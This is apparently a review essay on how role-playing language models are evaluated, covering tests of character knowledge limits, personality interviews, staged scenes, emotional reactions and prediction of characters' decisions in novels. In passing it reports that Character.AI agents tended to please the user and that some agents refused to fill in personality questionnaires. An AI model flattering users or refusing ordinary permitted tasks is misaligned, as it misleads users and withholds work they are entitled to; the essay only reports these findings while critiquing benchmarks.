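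The team tested models on a sample of 600 questions. GPT-4o answered 90% correctly when the character had been present at the event, but only 46% when the event was still in the character's future, though its instructions told it not to mention anything after the character's current point in the story. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to think step by step raised its score on future events only from 46.5% to 48.5%. *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (2025), which covers 24 models and six benchmarks, reports that such reasoning can make role-play worse.

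More specific help worked much better. Ahn and colleagues had the same model first work out when the event in the question took place. If the event was in the character's future, they added a hint not to answer the question. GPT-4o's score on future events rose to 94.5%. The model had enough knowledge of the plot to place the event, but without the hint it did not use that knowledge to limit what Harry said.

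The hints also lowered GPT-4o's personality score, from 6.26 to 6.02 out of 7. The rubric for this score includes speaking style, emotional reactions and values. Ahn and colleagues found that replies admitting ignorance sometimes conveyed less of the character's personality, and that the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, seemed to give higher scores to replies that revealed everything. The difference is small, but a developer who selects models by personality score alone will tend to choose those that give away the plot.

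### Recognising a limit and keeping to it

The RoleFact and TimeChara results are from 2024, and newer models have overcome part of the problem. *CHARM*, a benchmark by Han, Park and colleagues (September 2026), tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Its 40 characters, half real and half fictional, come from English-speaking countries, Spain, China, South Korea and Indonesia.

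CHARM checks each limit in two separate runs. In the awareness run, the model might play William Shakespeare and answer yes or no when asked whether he knows Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy in *The Queen's Gambit*. In the compliance run, it answers a multiple-choice question about who taught her chess. The correct choice for Shakespeare is "I cannot answer that question", one of the five options. Other questions concern modern objects, such as what he does when his smartphone battery dies.

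The table shows how often each model passed the two checks. The last two columns show how often a model denied the knowledge in the first run and then failed to decline in the second.

| Model | Awareness | Compliance | Denied, then answered: modern things | Denied, then answered: people from outside the character's world |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 18.9% | 65.0% | 78.0% |
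| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 45.2% | 4.5% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0% | 64.4% | 6.8% | 55.6% |

The two newer models rarely make this mistake with smartphones, but GPT-5.5 does worse than GPT-4o with people from outside the character's world. Across all characters, GPT-5.5 denied knowing the outsider in 643 of 732 cases, and the published rates imply that it then answered the question in all 643. It gave the factually correct answer in 519 cases.

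Han and colleagues conclude that models recognise the limit but fail to hold back what they know. To check this, they asked the model the same question while it played the outsider, in this case Beth Harmon. If it was right both times, they counted the case as a failure to suppress knowledge. This explanation fits the newer models well, accounting for about 79% of GPT-5.5's failures with outsiders and 95% of Gemini's. It accounts for only about 8% of GPT-4o's (47 of about 571), and that model mostly seems to have guessed. The paper reports 78.3% for GPT-4o because it leaves out all the cases in which the model chose a wrong answer.

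The wording of the test may cause some of the failures. The prompt for the compliance run tells the model to answer as the character, but also to select the correct answer. A model may treat "Who taught Beth Harmon how to play chess?" as a quiz question, whereas a question about Shakespeare's own smartphone still sounds like something an interviewer would ask him. When Han and colleagues put both questions to GPT-4o in one conversation, with the awareness question first, it correctly declined 80.6% of outsider questions, up from 10.4%. They point out that the model may only have been staying consistent with its previous answer. Developers could still try asking the awareness question first, though the researchers tested this only on GPT-4o.

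Another weakness of CHARM is that the right answer to every awareness question is "no" and the right answer to every compliance question is to decline, so a model that played every character as knowing nothing would get full marks. TimeChara guards against this by including events the character attended. A complete test of knowledge needs questions about both what a character knows and what it doesn't, preferably for the same character.

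### What high scores are worth

Users of a companion app will notice if Sherlock Holmes talks like a help desk agent or recommends a podcast. A high score on a test with specific questions is decent evidence that the model will avoid such mistakes, provided that human ratings support the test.

Matching a character's speaking style is weak evidence about what the character would choose, since a style rubric would also pass the version of Pell who forgives Mrs Dunn's debt. Knowledge tests mostly measure recall of past events, and a model can recall everything a character has done without being able to predict what the character would do next.

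Low knowledge scores matter more for deep fidelity than low style scores do. Suppose a model plays Romeo at Juliet's tomb. Romeo drinks the poison because he believes she is dead. A model that lets him know she is only asleep might have him wait for her to wake up. A test of decisions would mark this as wrong, although Romeo would do the same if he knew. The tester would have to check what the model's Romeo believed before concluding that the model misunderstands his character. A model could also get his beliefs right and his character wrong, for example by having him believe Juliet is dead and go home to Mantua.

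## Personality and behaviour

Novels don't include scores for traits such as agreeableness, so a personality test needs a way to turn speech or behaviour into numbers. Researchers have either interviewed the agent in character and inferred its traits from the answers, or put it in a scene and graded how it behaves.

### The interview

InCharacter, the interview test by Wang and colleagues, covers 32 well-known characters, including some from *Harry Potter* and *The Big Bang Theory*. It uses 14 psychological scales, most of which are lists of statements that people normally rate by how well each one describes them. The two main scales are the Big Five Inventory, which covers openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (roughly, a tendency to worry), and 16Personalities, a popular test that sorts people into types such as ISTJ. Others cover dark traits, emotional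 intelligence and motivation.

The best-performing version works like this:

1. A language model turns each statement into a question, and a person checks the wording. "Values artistic, aesthetic experiences" becomes a question about whether the character values them.
2. The agent answers in character. Each question opens a new conversation, so earlier answers can't influence later ones.
3. A judge model reads the answers about one trait, three or four at a time, and scores the trait. The researchers average these scores.
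4. They check whether the agent and the character fall on the same side of the scale, for example whether both are introverts.

For the two main scales, the reference personality for each character comes from the Personality Database, a website where people vote on characters' types. For example, a character counts as an extravert if more than 60% of voters choose that label, and as an introvert if fewer than 40% do. The researchers ignore traits on which the vote is closer. For the other scales, they recruited two or three people who knew each character.

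The judge was less accurate when it converted each answer into an option on the original questionnaire, with the scores then added up in the usual way, than when it rated a whole trait. On 100 cases that people had also labelled, GPT-4 scored 71% when converting single answers and 89% when rating a whole trait, with half marks for a near miss.

InCharacter reports 80.7% accuracy on single traits in 16Personalities, where random guessing would get half of them right. Agents matched their character on every trait in only 44.8% of cases. On the Big Five, the figures were 76.6% and 31.2%, so about two agents in three were on the wrong side of at least one trait. The measure is also coarse. If one agent played a character as a little careful with money and another played the same character as someone who counts the till twice a night, both would count as conscientious.

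The test separates good agents from bad ones. Characters on Character.AI scored 52% to 53%, hardly better than chance, and Wang and colleagues noticed that their answers tended to please the user. But GPT-3.5 did almost as well on 16Personalities with only a description of the character (78.5%) as it did when it could also search the character's dialogue (79.3%). An interview therefore partly measures whether a model uses the information in its profile. If Pell's profile says he is terrified of the workhouse, for example, a model can easily infer that he worries a lot.

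### Why not hand over the questionnaire

Wang and colleagues give two reasons not to have the agent fill in a personality questionnaire itself, although this would take less work than interviewing it. The instruction to fill in a form conflicts with the instruction to stay in character, and some agents refuse. An agent's answers on the form may also contradict how it talks. In their example, an agent playing Zhong Li, a refined character from the video game *Genshin Impact*, strongly disagrees that he values art, then praises it warmly when an interviewer asks.

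Agents that answered the 16Personalities questionnaire by choosing from fixed options matched their characters on 60% to 68% of traits, even when they could reason first. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* describes a more basic fault. Models often agree both that they are introverted and that they are extraverted, which people rarely do.

These are good reasons to distrust the boxes. The higher match rate is a weaker reason to trust the interview, because it supports the interview only if the agents have their characters' personalities. A judge that recognised Zhong Li could also raise the match rate by scoring him from memory. The researchers hid characters' names from the judge, but Zhong Li's answer about art mentions Liyue, the land he comes from. The comparison with human labels is better evidence, because the people and the judge read the same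 answers.

Questionnaires can work when the profile already consists of trait scores. In *Evaluating the ability of large language models to emulate personality*, GPT-4 played real people from their Big Five profiles, and its questionnaire scores closely matched theirs, though its answers were more consistent. The role-play became less robust as the roles grew more complex, and a character from a novel is a complex role.

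### What a trait score leaves out

A trait is a tendency averaged over many situations. Pell would score high on conscientiousness and neuroticism and low on agreeableness. A ship's surgeon who checks every dressing twice, sleeps badly and snaps at her patients might score the same. But the surgeon most fears having a death on her conscience, so if Mrs Dunn owed her four pounds at the start of a hard winter, she would cancel the debt, though rudely. Big Five scores can't distinguish her from Pell, because the two are alike in manner and differ in what they fear. InCharacter's motivation scales may narrow this gap, though they measure motives in general rather than how a character would treat a particular person such as Mrs Dunn.

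Characters can also be wrong about themselves. If asked whether he is generous, the shopkeeper Pell might sincerely say that he gives fair weight and has never cheated anyone, while readers who have seen him at the till would call him stingy. An agent that gave Pell's answer would be faithful to him but could lose marks for it, unless the judge recognised that Pell misjudges himself.

Even an accurate self-description need not predict what an agent will do. The broadest evidence comes from tests of groups, not characters. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, gave 45 models questions from 20 datasets of human answers. The prompt described a group of people, and the model had to predict what share of them chose each option. The score compares the model's error with the error of assuming an even split:

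score = 100 × (1 − distance from people to model / distance from people to even split)

The distance is half the sum of the differences between the shares. Suppose 80% of people would flip a switch to divert a runaway train. An even split is off by 0.3. A model that predicts 70% is off by 0.1 and scores 67, while one that predicts 40% is off by 0.4 and scores −33. (SimBench averages the lower distance over a whole dataset, so that a single evenly split question can't distort the result.)

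The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 overall. Models did best on surveys of opinions and self-descriptions, and worse when they had to predict choices, such as which gamble people would take or whom a self-driving car should spare. Letting the model reason for longer made no real difference. On Machiavellianism, the readiness to manipulate other people, even the best models often scored below zero, which means that guessing an even split would have been more accurate.

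Hu and colleagues link the results on Machiavellianism and conspiracy beliefs to training that steers models away from such views. This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because GPT-4.1 scored 61.9 on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism.

These models date from early 2025 or before, and predicting how a crowd divides is a different skill from playing one person. The "choices" were also answers to hypothetical questions, so SimBench compares two kinds of verbal answer. Still, the results for the two differed, which is a reason for caution about inferring a character's choices from an interview. The Machiavellianism result is a separate problem because that scale is itself a questionnaire, so a model playing Iago could get his self-description wrong as well as his conduct. His profile would help by telling the model that he schemes, whereas SimBench's prompts described only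 a population.

### Staged scenes

If self-description is weak evidence, researchers can instead watch how the character acts, as three tests do. *CharacterBox* (Wang, Lian and colleagues, 2025) runs scenes in a text world with a narrator. *CoSER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has models replay scenes from books, and *PersonaArena* (Shi, Lian and colleagues, 2026) has them play ordinary people in everyday situations.

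| | CharacterBox | CoSER | PersonaArena |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What goes in | 100 scenes, half taken from ten novels and scripts and half new | Conversations from 771 books, with profiles and motivations | 1,000 profiles based on blog posts, ten of them per run |
| Tested model plays | Every character | Every character | The main character only |
| Recorded | Speech, actions and their effects | Speech, actions and thoughts | Speech, actions and reactions |
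| Reference answer | None | The original conversation | None |
| Scoring | Seven scores from 1 to 5 | Flaws in four areas, each with a severity from 1 to 5 | Eight scores from 1 to 5 |

In one CharacterBox scene, Sun Wukong, the Monkey King from *Journey to the West*, stands outside a cave where the demon Red Boy holds his master. After a character acts, a narrator model (GPT-3.5) determines whom the action affects most, and that character responds. The narrator then determines the outcome and updates the surroundings and each character's position and state of mind. Afterwards, GPT-4 reads the whole record, writes a critique and gives scores, including ones for behavioural accuracy, personality and emotional expression.

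GPT-4, the judge, also scored highest of the nine models tested, averaging 3.93 in English and 4.34 in Chinese, while the small Phi-3.5-mini averaged about 2.6 in both. Three experts who knew the stories scored the same records, and their overall ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with GPT-4's. The correlation was 0.74 for whether a character adapted to events, but only 0.45 for personality and 0.48 for behavioural accuracy.

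A subtler problem is that the narrator can make decisions for the character. In the published example, the narrator writes that Red Boy's flames drive Wukong back and that he realises he must ask the bodhisattva Guanyin for help. Wukong does the same in the novel, so a reader of the record could easily credit the tested model with a choice that the narrator made.

### Replaying a scene from a book

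CoSER avoids invented outcomes by starting from what an author wrote. It calls its method given-circumstance acting, after the director Konstantin Stanislavski, who trained actors to perform within a scene's specified conditions. The tested model plays each character in turn, given the setting, the characters' profiles and that character's motivation. Characters can't see one another's thoughts or motivations. A second model picks who speaks next.

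A judge model then compares the new conversation with the original. According to *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), which uses the same evaluation, the judge lists specific flaws under storyline consistency, anthropomorphism (how human the characters seem), character fidelity and storyline quality, and rates each flaw's severity from 1 to 5. Suppose Pell refuses Mrs Dunn in two curt sentences in the book. If the model's Pell refuses and then makes her tea, the judge might record the tea as a flaw of severity 3.

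An itemised list of flaws is easier to check than a bare 7 out of 10, because a reader who thinks Pell might well make tea can see exactly where to disagree. That reader could be right, since the author could have written the scene differently. A judge that counts every departure from the book as a flaw is testing whether the model can reconstruct the text, while one that accepts every believable departure makes little use of the original. Most of the difficulty in the method is in deciding which departures to count as flaws.

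Wang and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to extract the original scenes from the books. The speech comes from the books, but Claude inferred some of the actions and thoughts from context. If the judge marks down Pell's inner thought, it may be comparing the role-playing model's guess with Claude's.

CoSER has still been influential, and Moral RolePlay reuses its scenes. Wang and colleagues trained two models on those scenes, and the larger, CoSER 70B, matched or beat GPT-4o on the scene test. On InCharacter, it scored 75.8%, in the same range as the GPT-3.5 agents of 2023. Despite its training on thousands of scenes from novels, it evidently did not do much better than those agents in an interview, though the set-ups may differ.

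*ACTOR*, a late-2026 comparison, includes excerpts from a CoSER scene about the design of a dome, which two models played separately from the same opening. In one version, a character called Tommaso soon addresses himself by name, and then he and his partner repeat almost the same description of a handshake. In the other, the characters discuss the dome's shape before lapsing into general reassurance. After a few turns, the models are no longer responding to the same situation. Because each model also plays every character in its scene, one character's mistake affects the next character's reply.

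### Ordinary people in ordinary scenes

PersonaArena deals with the second difficulty by having the tested model play only the main character, while Qwen3-32B plays everybody else and manages the setting. Shi and colleagues had a language model turn blog posts into character profiles with new names and personal details, rather than using famous characters. One character is Kendall Williams, an anxious 23-year-old dancer who goes to a barbershop with a friend and can't decide whether to cut off her long hair.

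A scene can end once the character has revealed enough about her background, personality, values, interests and experiences. Three judge models then score the record, and a fourth settles any large disagreement after reading the judges' reasons and evidence. GPT-5.1 had the highest average score, 3.96 out of 5, followed by GPT-4.1 with 3.95 and DeepSeek-V3.2 with 3.90. Each run used ten characters, so the 0.01 gap between the first two is not meaningful. Replacing the model that manages the setting changed scores by 0.04 to 0.14, but it did not change the order of the four models tested this way. Qwen3-32B did not score higher when it managed its own scenes.

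The panel's scores had an overall correlation of 0.68 with human ratings, compared with 0.67 for Qwen3-32B alone. Qwen3-32B was closer than the panel to the human ratings on four of the eight scores, including both that concern behaviour. This result, from Shi and colleagues' own figures, contradicts their claim that the panel agrees with people more than single judges do on all eight. The panel's clearest advantage over Qwen3-32B was on personality, where the correlations were 0.56 and 0.40.

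Shi and colleagues conclude that strong models keep the scene coherent but exaggerate one trait at the expense of the others, and that ordinary indecision is harder for them to portray than drama. The most useful findings are in the transcripts. In one scenario, Henry Long, a thoughtful, pragmatic and hesitant supermarket owner, is choosing tyres. GPT-5.1's Henry makes up his mind early, steps into another customer's way and flattens a warranty sheet on the counter as if marking his territory. Qwen3-32B's Henry keeps taking the same notebook out of his pocket. In another scenario, Caleb Black, a bank clerk who cares about both value for money and other people's opinions, is choosing a phone. GPT-5.1 has him worry mostly about how the phone will look at work.

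An interview would probably have missed this. Asked whether he thinks carefully before deciding, GPT-5.1's Henry would surely have said yes.

The instructions may be part of the cause, however. PersonaArena's prompt tells the agent that each action must significantly advance the story and that each line of dialogue must contain a new fact or a question. A man who can't make up his mind about tyres does neither. The prompt also requires actions to fit a reference plot, and in the plot for Kendall's scene she agrees to a gradual cut. An agent that follows this plot can show how she hesitates but can't change the outcome.

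The demand for new facts may also explain a reply that the researchers praise. Emma Butler, an introverted housewife, meets a former love in her garden, and GPT-5.1 has her ask whether he ever read a letter she left with his sister. The letter is not in the summary of her profile. GPT-5.1's reply makes a better scene than Qwen3-1.7B's, in which she asks both him and her mother whether she is being too quiet about her past. But nobody can say whether Emma wrote a letter, so the judges are partly rewarding good fiction.

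### Emotional reactions

A smaller unit of behaviour, such as the emotion of a single line, is easier to check. *EmoCharacter* (Feng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses dialogue from the sitcom *Friends* in which people labelled every line with one of seven emotions, including neutral. An agent playing one of the six main characters receives the conversation so far and produces the next line and its emotion. The test compares that emotion with the label on the real line. Its main score, emotional consistency, gives partial credit for similar emotions, so mistaking joy for surprise lowers the score less than mistaking it for sadness.

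All the models scored lower when they were given a character profile. GPT-4o, for example, scored 0.484 with no information about the character and 0.422 with a RoleLLM-style profile. However, GPT-3.5's lines were slightly closer in meaning to the real ones when it had a profile. Feng and colleagues also examined how each character moves from one emotion to the next. With profiles, the agents made the six friends differ from one another more than they do in the show. Agents playing Joey were mostly neutral, happy or surprised, and seldom angry or sad. The researchers suspect that this is due to either the models' training or profiles that emphasize the characters' good points.

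This looks like the same fault as Caleb's and Henry's, where the model overplays the character description. The low scores need careful interpretation, though, because about 45% of the single-exchange lines are neutral. An agent that labelled everything neutral would get roughly 0.27 on the strict version of the score, which gives no credit for near misses. With a RoleLLM-style profile, GPT-4o got 0.31 and GPT-3.5 got 0.26. A model with no character to play probably departs from neutral less often, which helps its score on this test.

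Fine-tuning a small Llama model on real dialogue raised its emotional consistency score from 0.408 to 0.499, above GPT-4o's. It also made the six friends too alike, which a developer who looked only at that score would have missed.

### Whether scenes are better evidence

Wang and colleagues defend CharacterBox with the proverb that a man is judged by his deeds and not by his words. This is sound advice about people, largely because acting means giving something up. Pell can call himself generous for free, but forgiving Mrs Dunn's debt would cost him four pounds. A language model playing Pell gives up nothing in either case, because it is only producing text, whether it writes that he strikes out the debt or tells an interviewer that he wouldn't.

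A better argument for scenes is that they are harder for the model, which has to balance several traits at once, respond to other people and keep going for many turns. Henry's tyres are an example of what can go wrong. Interview questions cover one trait at a time and often use almost the same words as the profile. ANIMASK also found that interview scores did not predict how much a profile changed a character's choices, which counts against relying on interviews.

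Scores from scenes are less certain than scores from interviews. GPT-4's trait ratings from InCharacter's interviews had a correlation of 0.93 with those of people who read the same answers. For the scenes in CharacterBox and PersonaArena, the correlations between judge models and people working from the same records were 0.69 and 0.68. The tasks differ, however. It is easier to judge how extraverted someone sounds than how well a model has played him, so the narrower question gets a clearer answer.

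Interviews are also easier to repeat than scenes. InCharacter asks every agent the same questions, and over three runs its trait scores had a standard deviation of less than 6% of the scale. In a scene, the other characters, the narrator and chance all affect what the agent has to respond to. A trait may also never come up, as with the sparse features that CharacterBench draws out with questions.

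Scenes are better evidence of whether a model can sustain a character, while interviews are better evidence of whether it has understood the character's traits. Only a scene that leads to a real choice, and that the tester runs more than once, is good evidence of what the character would choose. A single transcript in which Pell forgives Mrs Dunn could pass as a believable lapse, but if he forgives her in fourteen runs out of twenty, the model is not playing Pell faithfully.

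## Predicting a character's decisions

A tester can stop a novel just before a character makes a choice, ask the model what the character does next, and compare the answer with what happens in the book. The best-known test of this kind is LifeChoice, from *Character is Destiny* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). It has 1,462 four-option questions (1,401 in the first version), each based on a decision point from one of 388 novels. The answers can be scored without a judge model, and random guessing gets 25% right.

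### The questions

Xu and colleagues started from SuperSummary, a website where literary experts publish character descriptions, chapter summaries and analyses of books. They left out non-fiction, stories with flashbacks and very popular novels, which models might have memorized. For each remaining novel, they used GPT-4 to identify, from the experts' material, a major choice for each important character, the motive behind it and the chapters that lead up to it. GPT-4 then wrote a scenario, a question and three wrong options. Ten students scored the questions out of 8, partly on how tempting the wrong options were, and the researchers kept those that averaged more than 6.

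In one item, the model plays Jean Valjean, the former convict in Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, who has become a respected mayor under a new identity. A court is about to condemn an innocent man who looks like him. Valjean can:

- keep silent and let the man take the punishment
- persuade the man to run away
- go to court and reveal the truth
- look for legal loopholes that might save them both

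In Hugo's novel, Valjean goes to court, so the third option is correct. A model that can only imitate how Valjean talks has no way to work this out, because the answer depends on whether his conscience matters more to him than his freedom and position.

In the item's scenario, however, Valjean has already adopted the girl Cosette, whereas in the novel he has not yet met her. Having a child to look after gives him a better reason to keep silent, so the choice is harder than the one Hugo wrote.

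### What the model reads

In principle, the model gets the whole story up to the decision, but this was too long for most models in 2024, so Xu and colleagues gave them a profile instead. The profile contained a description of the character, at most 5,000 tokens long, and "memories", which were passages found by searching the earlier chapters.

The researchers also proposed a better search method, CHARMAP. The model first picks out the parts of the description that bear on the choice. The program then searches the book for passages related to those parts, rather than to the question. Suppose the question is whether Pell forgives Mrs Dunn's debt. An ordinary search would return other scenes about debts. With CHARMAP, the model would first pick out the detail that Pell's father died in the workhouse, and the search could then find the chapter where that happened.

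The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in the 2024 results, both with the profile alone and when the researchers also told it the character's motive.

| What GPT-4 received | Profile only | Profile and motive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passages from a keyword search | 26.08% | 75.88% |
| Passages from a search by meaning | 35.66% | 78.24% |
| Description by a language model | 47.02% | 86.47% |
| Description by experts | 55.17% | 90.23% |
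| Expert description and passages | 62.92% | 95.46% |
| Expert description and CHARMAP passages | 67.95% | 96.87% |

With only a keyword search, GPT-4 did barely better than chance. This suggests that it could not identify the right option from its wording alone, which is a good sign for the quality of the questions.

Expert descriptions helped more than those written by a model. They may be better, but the experts had also finished the book. GPT-4 cut their descriptions off at the decision point, but the remaining text can still hint at the decision. For example, an expert who knows that Valjean will give himself up is likely to dwell on his conscience from the start.

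The choice of model mattered less than the profile. With CHARMAP, accuracy ranged from 61.62% for GPT-3.5 to 67.95% for GPT-4.

### How well people do

Three students who read the full text up to the decision answered 92.01% of questions correctly. This figure is imprecise because the questions covered only six novels, with three to five characters per novel, so there were at most 30 different questions. If the students got 23 out of 25 right, for example, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 75% to 98%.

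The students also answered from the same profiles as GPT-4. With the expert description and ordinary passages, they scored 66.82% and GPT-4 scored 63.05%. With CHARMAP, they scored 74.78% and GPT-4 scored 68.10%. Most of the students' advantage therefore came from reading the book. But Claude 3.5 scored 64.83% with the full text and 67.13% with CHARMAP. The models of 2024 evidently couldn't use a whole novel as well as the students could, even when it fitted in the prompt.

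### Character and plot

Some choices reveal more about a character than others. If Pell's shop caught fire, running out would reveal little about him because anyone would do it, but going back in for the till would be characteristic of him.

Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 sort the decisions into character-driven ones, which come from personality, emotions, relationships, values or personal goals, and plot-driven ones, which come from outside events such as a war, a pursuit or a betrayal. Valjean's decision counts as character-driven. The figures below are simple averages of the published scores for the five character-driven and seven plot-driven categories.

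| What GPT-4 received | Character-driven | Plot-driven |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description only | 56% | 45% |
| Passages only | 32% | 47% |
| Both | 60% | 51% |
| CHARMAP | 63% | 58% |

Descriptions help more with character-driven choices, probably because they sum up a whole life. Passages help more with plot-driven choices, which may depend on a single event. In a smaller experiment with 40 characters, Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4 increasing amounts of the story. Its accuracy started near chance for both kinds of choice, then improved fairly steadily for character-driven choices but could change abruptly for plot-driven ones.

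The direction of these differences is more believable than their size. Only one of the 12 categories reaches CHARMAP's overall accuracy of 67.95%, so the breakdown and the overall score are very unlikely to come from the same set of answers.

Character-driven questions are a better test of deep fidelity than plot-driven ones, because a model can answer a plot-driven question correctly from the situation alone, without considering the character.

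### Telling the model the motive

When GPT-4 was given the character's motive as well as the profile, its accuracy rose from 62.92% to 95.46%. This does not necessarily mean that a model given a character's motive can work out what the character will do.

The motive text for Valjean describes him as honest, just and moral, but then adds that he "decides to turn himself in to save another innocent person", which paraphrases the correct option. A model could choose that option by matching the two sentences, without understanding anything about honesty or Valjean.

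An item from *The Godfather* has a similar problem. Michael Corleone's motives include avenging his father, and only one of the four options contains the word "avenging". Two examples aren't enough to estimate how many of the motive texts reveal the answer, but they are unlikely to be the only ones, because GPT-4 wrote the texts from material that describes the decisions. Even with the nearly useless keyword search, the motive raised GPT-4's accuracy from 26% to 76%.

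Xu and colleagues take the high scores as a sign that the motives are reasonable, which is fair because the scores show that the motives fit the correct answers. To test whether knowing a motive is enough to predict a decision, they would have to tell the model what Valjean values but not what he decides. Even that might not settle the question, because an honest and just man could also look for a legal way to save both people.

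### Newer scores

For the published version of *Character is Destiny*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) enlarged the dataset to 2,512 decisions from 470 novels and dropped the motive condition. OpenAI's o1 had the best score with an ordinary profile, 61.12%, and reached 65.28% with CHARMAP. Both scores are slightly below GPT-4's from the year before, but the set of questions was different. The human score of 92.01% and the breakdown by motive are exactly the same as in the earlier version, so both probably come from the older dataset.

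The new version also includes a test without answer options. The model writes what the character would do, and a smaller language model estimates the probability that this text implies the real decision. The best average was 49%, again from o1 with CHARMAP. Better profiles still led to better scores, which is some evidence that the multiple-choice results don't depend entirely on the options. But in the rows for retrieved passages alone, the new scores are identical to the multiple-choice accuracies, which looks like a copying error.

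In 2026, the strongest models came much closer to the students' score. GPT-5 scored 85.53% in *HumanLLM* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), and GPT-5.4 scored 87% in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*. The second paper gives its sample size as 100 questions in one place and 600 in another. If it was 100, GPT-5.4's true accuracy could be between about 79% and 92%, so it is unclear whether the model is still behind the students.

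Part of the rise in scores since 2024 may come from easier conditions. In the verbal feedback study, models read a biography averaging about 26,000 characters (about 6,500 tokens), and a general Qwen model with 8 billion parameters scored 67%, higher than o1 with CHARMAP. Yet the much larger Qwen3-32B scored 47.71% in *HumanLLM*. LifeChoice scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, although GPT-5.4's lead over the 8-billion-parameter model within the verbal feedback study is large enough to suggest a real difference.

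The verbal feedback study also trained the small Qwen model. A judge model criticised each answer, the small model tried again after seeing the criticism, and the training rewarded good answers from both attempts. This raised its LifeChoice score to 80%, compared with 69% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

It is unclear what the model learned from this. In the published LifeChoice examples, the correct answer tends to be the boldest one. Valjean gives himself up, Michael Corleone kills his enemies, and Amelia Choquet, a police cadet in *A Great Reckoning*, defies a professor who threatens to expel her. A model could score well on such items by learning that characters in novels are brave. Separate scores for characters who give in or compromise would help rule this out.

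Training for role-play doesn't necessarily help. CoSER-8B, which was trained on conversations from novels, scored 52% on LifeChoice in the same study, 15 points below the general Qwen model. This could mean that a model can learn how characters talk without learning how they choose, but the score is weak evidence about CoSER-8B's grasp of character because the model probably has trouble with the multiple-choice format. It also scored 0% on a set of four-option maths questions, where guessing would get about a quarter right.

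### Yes or no

To answer RPEval's yes-or-no questions, the model reads only a short description of a synthetic character and a message from someone else, rather than a novel. El Boudouri and colleagues divide the 6,079 items into decisions and moral choices.

In a moral item, the model plays Detective Simon Hayes, who plants evidence and cares more about his career than the truth. A colleague says there is barely any evidence against a suspect and asks whether Hayes really wants to risk convicting the wrong man. The expected answer is yes. This answer follows almost directly from the description, so the item mainly tests whether the model will play an unpleasant character, which its safety training may discourage.

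One decision item concerns Almhil, an elf warrior who trained as a smith and longs to become a legend. Almhil hears that the Royal Armory needs smiths to make enchanted weapons. The expected answer is again yes, but Almhil is also on the run from punishment, and a fugitive might have good reason to avoid a royal employer.

Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 73.86% of the decision and moral items as expected, and GPT-4o answered 71.41%. The small Llama 3.2 1B scored 29.59%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, possibly because it failed to give a clear yes or no. El Boudouri and colleagues publish only a combined score, so we can't tell whether models do worse on decisions or moral choices.

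The expected answers come from the volunteers' vote, which is a weaker filter than its 70% threshold suggests. Scenarios had about five responses on average, and if five people answered by tossing coins, at least four would agree 37.5% of the time. Some of the surviving answers may therefore depend on who happened to vote.

### More than one plausible choice

Both tests assume that each question has one right answer. This is a serious problem for fiction, because good novels surprise their readers, and characters who could only have acted one way are usually dull.

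For example, Hugo spends a whole chapter on the night when Valjean argues himself into keeping silent and out of it again, and Valjean is still undecided when he sets off for the court. A reader who stopped there could reasonably expect him to turn back and keep silent. A model that predicted silence based on a close reading of this struggle would score zero, the same as a model whose prediction was based on a complete misreading of him.

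The way GPT-4 wrote the wrong options adds to the difficulty. Xu and colleagues asked it for choices that the character might make but that are "not the optimal choice", so a model that picks one may only be disagreeing with the author. They describe the options differently, as plausible for an arbitrary person. If that were accurate, picking one would suggest that the model doesn't know this particular character.

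Sometimes the options also overlap. Amelia's professor has demanded sex in return for her place at the academy. She can accept, reject his advances and refuse to be intimidated, report him, or try to transfer. The correct answer is that she rejects him, but reporting him or leaving would also be a way of rejecting him. In the scenario, the professor threatens her "upon refusal", which largely rules out acceptance. A careful test-taker could choose the broadest remaining option without knowing anything about Amelia.

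Xu and colleagues respond that important choices in high-quality novels follow from character. They told GPT-4 to pick only decisions with a reason that appears earlier in the text. This answers part of the objection well, because a surprising choice can still make sense in hindsight, and a model given the same pages should be able to predict it.

But the defence holds partly because of how the researchers selected the choices. If they leave out choices that the earlier text doesn't explain, the rest will look predictable, and the scores will be little help in judging how models handle a character who breaks a pattern.

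A model may also be predicting what the author would write rather than what the character would do. In the 2025 results, accuracy was 67% for science fiction and 64% for romance, but only 42% for crime novels. Xu and colleagues suggest that characters in science fiction and romance tend to follow familiar types. If that is right, some of the correct answers come from knowing how such stories usually go.

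*ACTOR* tries to avoid the problem by using wrong options that fit the situation but not the character. Its 17,560 questions come from 143 literary works. One question describes a man who used to be cold and dismissive of the poor but has become generous, and who pretends to be stern when his clerk arrives late. The test hides his name, but he is recognisably Scrooge. In the book he raises the clerk's salary, but a small Qwen model had him punish the clerk. Few readers would defend that choice, because it fits Scrooge only as he was before he changed.

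Other items are less clear. In one, the profile gives only a woman's occupation, and she has to decide whether to pass on some information. The correct reply is "Certainly not", but the small model chose "I'll tell". It is hard to see how that reply could be out of character when the profile includes almost nothing about her character.

A test may also be easier when its wrong options are more obviously wrong. Qwen3-32B scored 78.30% on *ACTOR* and 47.71% on LifeChoice, though the two tests supplied different material. Training on *ACTOR*'s pairs of real and invented actions raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 77% to 86%, with a similar gain on books it had not trained on. The same process produced the wrong options for training and testing, so part of the gain may come from learning to recognise invented actions.

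### What agreement between readers would show

The best way to check whether the questions are fair would be to have several people who don't know the books read each story up to the decision point and independently choose an option. If nearly all of them chose what the author chose, a model that chose differently would have made a mistake. If they agreed with one another but not with the author, either the question would be faulty or the author's choice would be surprising. If they were split, the text would leave the choice open.

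Agreement would also put a limit on the score that a model could fairly be expected to reach. Suppose that for each question *i*, a share *pᵢ* of well-informed readers pick the most popular option. If authors choose in the same proportions as readers, the best accuracy anyone could expect over *N* questions is:

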